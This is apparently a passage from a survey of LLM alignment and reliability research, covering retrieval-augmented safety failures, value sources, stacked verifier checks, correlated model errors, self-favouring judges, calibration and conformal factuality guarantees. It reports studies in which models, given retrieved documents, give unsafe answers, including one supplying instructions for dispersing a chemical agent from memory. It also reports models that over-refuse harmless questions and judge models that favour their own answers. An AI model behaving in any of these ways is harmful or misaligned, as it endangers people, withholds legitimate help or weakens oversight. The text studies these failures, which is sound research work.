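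The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the team generated eight answers to each harmful request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had previously produced an unsafe answer. The student's internal activity tended to be closer to its activity before safety training when it gave unsafe answers. The team therefore generated eight answers and kept the one whose activity had the lowest cosine similarity to that of the student before safety training. This reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered maths scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%.

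### Looking up rules and values

A system can instead retrieve the relevant rule when it answers, as it would a fact. Developers can then change the rule by editing a document, whereas changing a policy the model has memorised requires retraining. But Pathmanathan and Huang point out that including a full policy in every prompt is slow, and that the model may overlook the rule it needs. Retrieving only the relevant rule shortens the prompt, but the search may miss that rule.

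Past decisions can work the same way, as in the system that challenges a person's decision using similar cases. The usual source for cultural values is the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, migration and politics. *Self-Alignment* (2024) puts a country's survey answers into the prompt as examples for the model to follow. ValuesRAG (2025) retrieves summaries of the values of survey respondents with relevant backgrounds. *Cultural Palette* (2024) blends contributions from several model agents, organised around five continents, to suit a particular country.

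Survey answers don't translate directly into a rule for one conversation, because matching a population's opinions is a different goal from suiting the person who asked. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) represents a culture as a list of numbers, each the share of people who support a position. Suppose 70% of people in a region disapprove of drinking. An assistant that always assumes disapproval will be right about 70% of local users. One that assumes disapproval 70% of the time, at random, will match the population's split of opinion, but it will be right about an individual user only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

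*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines a related trade-off between matching a culture's values and preserving diversity. It also acknowledges that survey data can be dated, unrepresentative or lacking in context. The survey wave it describes ran from 2017 to 2021, and attitudes can change quickly. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of remote work, which many employers saw as unprofessional before the pandemic. General questions about values may also fail to predict what people want in a particular situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) therefore studies the values people reveal in realistic tasks as well as their answers to abstract questionnaires.

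### When retrieval makes answers less safe

Retrieved facts can undermine the norms a model learned in training. Sparrow's search results, for example, helped it break its rule against giving medical advice. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale. It put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without retrieval and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A safety model judged the answers. Two models judged the documents, and a document counted as harmful only if both agreed that it was.

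The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models. In the last column, at least one of the five documents was harmful.

| Model | No retrieval | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
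| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful documents raised the rates most, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained any. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with these sets and 7.9% of the time with harmless ones. Harmful sets therefore contributed about 1.7 percentage points (0.053 × 31.5%) to its overall unsafe rate of 9.2%, and harmless sets about 7.5 (0.947 × 7.9%), which is more than four fifths of the total. A perfect filter for harmful documents would still leave a rate of around 8%, compared with 0.3% without retrieval.

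An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added dangerous details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. The team suspects that the model puts helpfulness first because summarising documents is so unlike the examples in safety training. The risk rose with the number of documents, but even one could change a model's behaviour.

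Gemma's low rate was misleading. The model also refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test and was much less accurate than the others, so it may have seemed safe because it was bad at using documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these explanations by controlling which documents the models received. They asked five newer open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models answered accurately, which is usually undesirable for harmful questions.

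| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety models also judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was harmful. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. This confirms that safety without retrieval doesn't guarantee safety with it. Qwen was the third safest model without documents but the least safe when they contained the answer.

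The newer study revises the claim about harmless documents, finding that they can lead to harmful answers but that this depends heavily on the model. When the documents covered the topic without giving the answer, harm clearly rose only for Qwen. It rose slightly for Phi and was roughly at or below the starting level for the other three. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given related documents, it said they didn't contain the answer, then supplied instructions from memory. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show whether newer models are generally safer.

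Random documents produced the least harm, which suggests that a longer prompt isn't enough to cause the problem. But the models often declined to answer because the documents lacked the information, and those refusals would disappear once the search improved. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small open models, since asking these questions would have broken the commercial providers' terms of service. They also tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

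The three safety models often disagreed about what was harmful. On questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of answers and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies don't cover fraud, so it can pass an answer that helps someone commit it. An automatic safety score therefore depends on which norms people chose to include.

### Whose norms should count?

One way to choose which norms a model follows is to go with the majority of raters. This is simple and needs no written theory of good behaviour, but a minority can lose every vote, and the raters may not resemble the people who use the model. A policy written by experts is more consistent and can explicitly protect minorities. Anthropic's early constitution, for example, drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a few people at a company still choose and interpret the documents.

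Public deliberation gives more people a say. Huang and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process was fair. Their own process, however, left out people unfamiliar with generative AI and everyone outside the US, and the researchers decided which statements were in scope. Selecting for consensus also favours principles that few people would dispute, although the hardest decisions often involve disputed ones.

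The formula for combining votes also matters, and choosing one is a decision about fairness. Stanczak and colleagues suggest borrowing rules from welfare economics. One rule multiplies the groups' benefits, much as the consensus score does, and another counts only the benefit to the worst-off group. Suppose 95% of one group and 75% of another support principle C, while 80% of both support principle D. C wins under the first rule (0.71 against 0.64), but D wins under the second (80% against 75%).

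The last option is to give different communities different answers. This suits customs such as drinking, where people can follow different rules without much harm to one another. It works less well when a community's norm would harm some of its own members. Stanczak and colleagues also warn that specialised models could fragment values, while a general model may handle local rules badly.

Stanczak and colleagues compare training to a contract to explain why no list of rules will be enough. The developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the reward sets the terms. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every possible request and answer, which nobody can write. Even a short term such as "no harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful. Customs, courts and other institutions fill the gaps in ordinary contracts, and Stanczak and colleagues want the public to help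 fill them for AI. They acknowledge that the comparison can mislead, because it suggests a neat agreement between two parties and can hide conflicts over who has power.

Someone can accept all this and still want the rules written down. Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles, and that the alternative is to leave them hidden in tens of thousands of ratings that nobody can summarise. People can read a short list, object to it and change it without collecting new ratings. OpenAI adds that a model learns a boundary more efficiently from the text of a rule than from examples. These are good reasons to write rules down, but they aren't reasons for any particular group to write them.

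They also don't show that a model will follow the rules as intended. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thinks the method is good at preventing mistakes within a fixed set of rules. But if the rules are wrong, or the model's goals differ from their purpose, teaching it to reason about them could make matters worse.

### Finding a rule and applying it

Retrieval can find the wording of a rule and sometimes show whether the rule applies. In the ibuprofen example, a system that retrieved the FDA's exemption for low-dose aspirin could have answered correctly without the pharmacist.

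Retrieval can find an exception only if someone has written it down. A reader's comment on thezvi's post describes industrial equipment that operators sometimes have to run beyond its stated limits to prevent something worse. The operators know the engineers allowed a margin, but they learned this from one another, and it isn't in the manual.

Another comment asks what a model should do when every option might break a rule. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of breaking a major rule and the other has a 99% chance of breaking a minor one. If breaking the major rule is L times as bad, the first action has the lower expected harm when

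$$0.01\,L < 0.99$$

or when L is below 99. Retrieving both rules wouldn't supply L unless their authors had stated it, and few policies rank their rules so precisely. Past cases can narrow the range, but someone still has to judge which cases are similar enough.

The tests of deliberative alignment also suggest that a model can learn a rule without always applying it. Pathmanathan and Huang's student models gave both safe and unsafe answers, even though their training was the same each time they answered a request. Retrieving the policy might have given them the rule again, but it wouldn't guarantee that they applied it.

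For the team's evening out, a search could show whether alcohol is legal in the region, and a survey could show how many people disapprove of it. A principle about respecting local customs could then lead the model to reconsider the bar. These steps don't show whether the team would enjoy a bar, whether local colleagues are coming, or whether an invitation would put them in an awkward position. The assistant could recommend a restaurant that doesn't serve alcohol and ask who will be there.

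## When does adding another check reduce errors?

Another check reduces errors if it catches mistakes that the earlier checks missed and doesn't reject too many good answers. This is true whether the check is a search, a revision step, a second model or a person.

Suppose a system writes 100 wrong answers, and two checks each catch 70% of errors when tested alone. The first check leaves 30 errors. If the second misses errors independently of the first, it catches 70% of those 30 and leaves 9. But errors that get past one check are often hard for the next one to catch too. If the second check catches only 20% of the remaining 30, it leaves 24. Developers who test each check separately can't know whether to expect 9 errors or 24.

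### What false alarms cost

Checks also flag correct answers. Suppose each check flags 10% of the correct answers it receives, and a person spends five minutes on each flagged answer.

| Check | Errors caught | False alarms | Reviewer's time | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 90 | 13.3 hours | 11 minutes |
| Second, independent misses | 21 | 81 | 8.5 hours | 24 minutes |
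| Second, shared misses | 6 | 81 | 7.3 hours | 73 minutes |

These figures are based on the assumption that the reviewer recognises every error, which is optimistic given automation bias. However, two similar checks may wrongly flag the same answers, which the reviewer then has to read only once.

If the system discards flagged answers instead of sending them to a person, extra checks can eventually make the surviving answers less reliable. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the mathematics. Suppose about 23 of the 100 errors get past every check, and each check catches about 91% of the rest. Then, as before, about 30 errors remain after one check and 24 after two. The share of surviving answers that are wrong falls from 10% to 3.6% after one check and 3.2% after two, then rises to 3.5% after three and about 7% after ten. The first two checks remove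 nearly all the errors that the checks can catch. The third therefore passes 98% of the remaining errors, but it passes only 90% of the right answers.

Assuming that checks miss errors independently can make a system look far safer than it is. In one of Han's calculations, half the answers are wrong at first and each check misses 30% of errors. If the misses are independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks would be wrong, compared with 4.7% if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. These results are theoretical, so they show how much correlation could matter but not how strong it is in real systems.

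### How often do models share errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

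A majority vote can correct errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as it probably did for GPT-3.5 on school maths, but it can't correct errors that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found that voting among programs brought less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent.

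Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The estimate uses the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

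By the same formula, ten people were equivalent to 5.8 votes on these items. The comparison favours people because a majority of human opinions determined the right answer.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that grades answers may also favour its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. All eight were biased towards their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed the same answers. Because the models are ranking the same answers, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the gap by only 0.09 positions. The study compares the models' rankings with each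 other, so it can't show which ranking was medically right.

Not all judges favor their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that some underrated their own answers, and that judges' scores for their own answers differed from other judges' scores by −38% to +90%. Excluding a model's own answers doesn't solve the problem, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

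Shared errors can produce this pattern even without any preference for a familiar style. If the judge and the writer both rely on the old 30-week limit for ibuprofen, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

### What makes a check different

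A different model can help if it is different enough. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's value as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the first check accepts 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its value is 96.4% minus 90%, or 6.4 percentage points.

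Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models, which already check their work while answering, gained almost nothing from checking it again.

Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Developers can measure the overlap directly by collecting errors that the first check missed in their own system and counting how many the second check catches.

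Whether another check helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that models were better at checking maths and logic than facts, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. For facts, another source will often help more than another model, which may have learned the same outdated information.

Software can run formal tests, such as checking whether a link works, a sum adds up or a page is past its review date. *SoK* (2026) points out that formal verification can guarantee a result in every case, but only within an explicit specification. For example, a date test doesn't show whether a recent page is right. A person can add knowledge that the system lacks, as the pharmacist did with low-dose aspirin.

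A single model can provide somewhat different checks if each prompt tells it to look for different faults. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), combining several specialised prompts improved open models' accuracy at judging proofs by up to 9.1%.

### When to answer, search, abstain or call a person

To decide what to do with an answer, a system needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and only 150 (75%) are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

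The system should then choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. Suppose a wrong answer does $50 of harm, abstaining costs the user $5, and calling a person costs $3. If the person is wrong 2% of the time, calling them has an expected cost of $3 + 0.02 × $50, or $4. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50, where p is the chance of being right. The system should therefore answer when p is above 92% and otherwise call a person. If nobody is available, it should abstain when p is below 90%.

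Another search is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose p is 80% and a ten-cent search is equally likely to raise it to 98% or lower it to 62%. At 98% the system answers, at an expected cost of $1, and at 62% it calls a person for $4. Including the search, the average cost is $2.60, compared with $4 for calling a person straight away.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a similar limit when models answered questions in African languages. Recalibration brought stated confidence closer to the actual success rate, but it didn't change the share of questions the models could answer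 without exceeding their English error rate, because rescaling confidence doesn't change which answers rank above others.

Asking a model to check its own answers sometimes ranks their reliability better than word probabilities do. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about. On school science questions, 36.9% of its answers were wrong when confidence was measured by the average probability of its words, and 27.1% when it was measured by a self-check. On TruthfulQA, the self-check lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a different probability measure lowered it to 37.5%.

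Disagreement between models can also determine which items a person reviews. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 items, and at least one judge had dissented on about 251 of those errors. Sending every disputed item to a perfect reviewer would catch about 90% of the errors. But it would mean reviewing 681 items, and the reviewer would not see the 29 errors on which all the models agreed.

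### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold. Their method removes doubtful claims and keeps the rest of the answer:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The system scores each claim. In the most successful version, GPT-4 answers the question five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
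3. People label the claims in a set of example answers. For each answer, the system finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
4. The system sorts these thresholds and picks one high enough for the chosen target. It then drops any claim in a new answer that scores below it.

With 50 labelled examples and a 90% target, the system picks the 46th lowest threshold, since 51 × 0.9 rounds up to 46. If the new question comes from the same mix as the examples, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The chance that the 46th threshold is high enough is therefore at least 46/51, or 90.2%. In general, the guarantee is

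$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where α is the permitted error rate. The guarantee doesn't depend on good scores, but poor scores force the system to remove more true claims. In tests without retrieval, the share of GPT-4's biographies with no unsupported claims rose from about 25% to 80%, at the cost of roughly half the claims. On maths problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share by about 15 points.

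The guarantee applies to the average over all questions. If common questions make up 90% of the total, a system could meet a 90% target by answering 98% of them correctly and only 18% of the rest. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a later extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives separate guarantees for different groups of questions.

### Tests of the guarantee with retrieval

In 2025, Feng and colleagues adapted the method to RAG. Their system scores a claim highly if it resembles a passage that also resembles the question. This takes little compute, but similarity doesn't show whether a claim is true.

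In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested this score on systems that search several times. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But an empty answer counts as a success, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers had any content left after filtering.

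A month later, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let GPT-6 Luna decide when to search again. The table shows how error varies with the share of questions answered. A question counts as "answered" if at least one claim remained, and "faulty" is the share of those answers with an unsupported claim.

| Target | Natural Questions: answered | Faulty | HotpotQA: answered | Faulty | TriviaQA: answered | Faulty |
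|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 34.7% | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 21.9% | 97.7% | 17.3% | 98.5% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 15.5% | 79.6% | 11.2% | 74.4% | 10.6% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 36.5% | 4.8% | 51.2% | 4.4% |

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system met the 95% target because empty answers counted towards it, even though 10.9% of the non-empty answers were faulty. Per 1,000 questions, filtering cut faulty answers from 347 to 19 but also cut fully supported ones from 653 to 154.

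These results are hard to generalise for two reasons. The test used only 30 labelled examples at a time, so a 95% target meant using the highest of their 30 thresholds, and one unusual example could set a threshold that removed every claim from most answers. GPT-6 Luna also labelled the claims in its own answers. If it repeats its errors when labelling, much as similar models share errors, the guarantee covers only whether the model labels the claims as true, not whether they are true.

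The assumption that new questions resemble the labelled ones is also fragile. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to other models' answers. The share of fully factual answers could then fall below the target, especially on maths. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A new model, a changed index or new medical advice may therefore require new labels.

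*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea at an earlier step, to choose which passages the model reads. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but the guarantee again depended on how the retriever worked.

Better scoring could reduce the loss of good claims, and it needn't take much computation. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat large language models at scoring claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

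### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a health assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, 1,000 of them wrong, and its developers have another $1,000 a month to spend. The money would pay for better retrieval or another revision round on every answer, at ten cents each, or for 200 human reviews at $5 each. About 70% of the errors begin with search, as in the audit of news chatbots. The other rates in this example are invented.

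| Use of the money | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better retrieval | 30% of 700 = 210 | 0.5% of 9,000 = 45 | 165 |
| Another revision round | 15% of 1,000 = 150 | 1% of 9,000 = 90 | 60 |
| Review of 200 random answers | 70% of 20 = 14 | 1% of 180 ≈ 2 | 12 |
| Review of 200 flagged answers, half of them wrong | 70% of 100 = 70 | 1% of 100 = 1 | 69 |

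Better retrieval is the best choice here, much as reranking mattered more than feedback in OpenScholar. But if retrieval caused only 300 of the errors, the net gain from improving it would fall to 45, and reviewing flagged answers would be the best choice. By the one-round formula, revision would increase errors if it broke 2% of right answers instead of 1%, because it would fix 150 answers and break 180.

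Counting all errors equally also ignores differences in how much harm they do. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 errors are dangerous, and 16 of those are in the answers to 200 questions about medicines in pregnancy. Reviewing those 200 answers would catch about 11 dangerous errors, while better retrieval would fix about four. If one dangerous error does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones, review prevents more harm, even though it fixes far fewer answers.

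The developers could also split the money. Running the better search on only the 2,000 least confident answers would cost $200. If those answers contain 600 errors, 420 of them from search, it would fix 126 errors and introduce about seven. The remaining $800 would pay for 160 reviews of flagged answers, and if half of those are wrong, the reviewers would remove about 55 more errors. The net reduction of 174 errors is slightly larger than the reduction from spending everything on retrieval.

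To replace the invented rates with real ones, the developers could read 300 answers and trace each error to its cause. That sample would contain about 30 errors, enough to show whether most come from search. It would be far too small to measure how often a new step makes a correct answer wrong, since a rate of 0.5% would produce only one or two cases. To measure that rate, they could run the new step on thousands of past answers and have a person read only those whose meaning changed.
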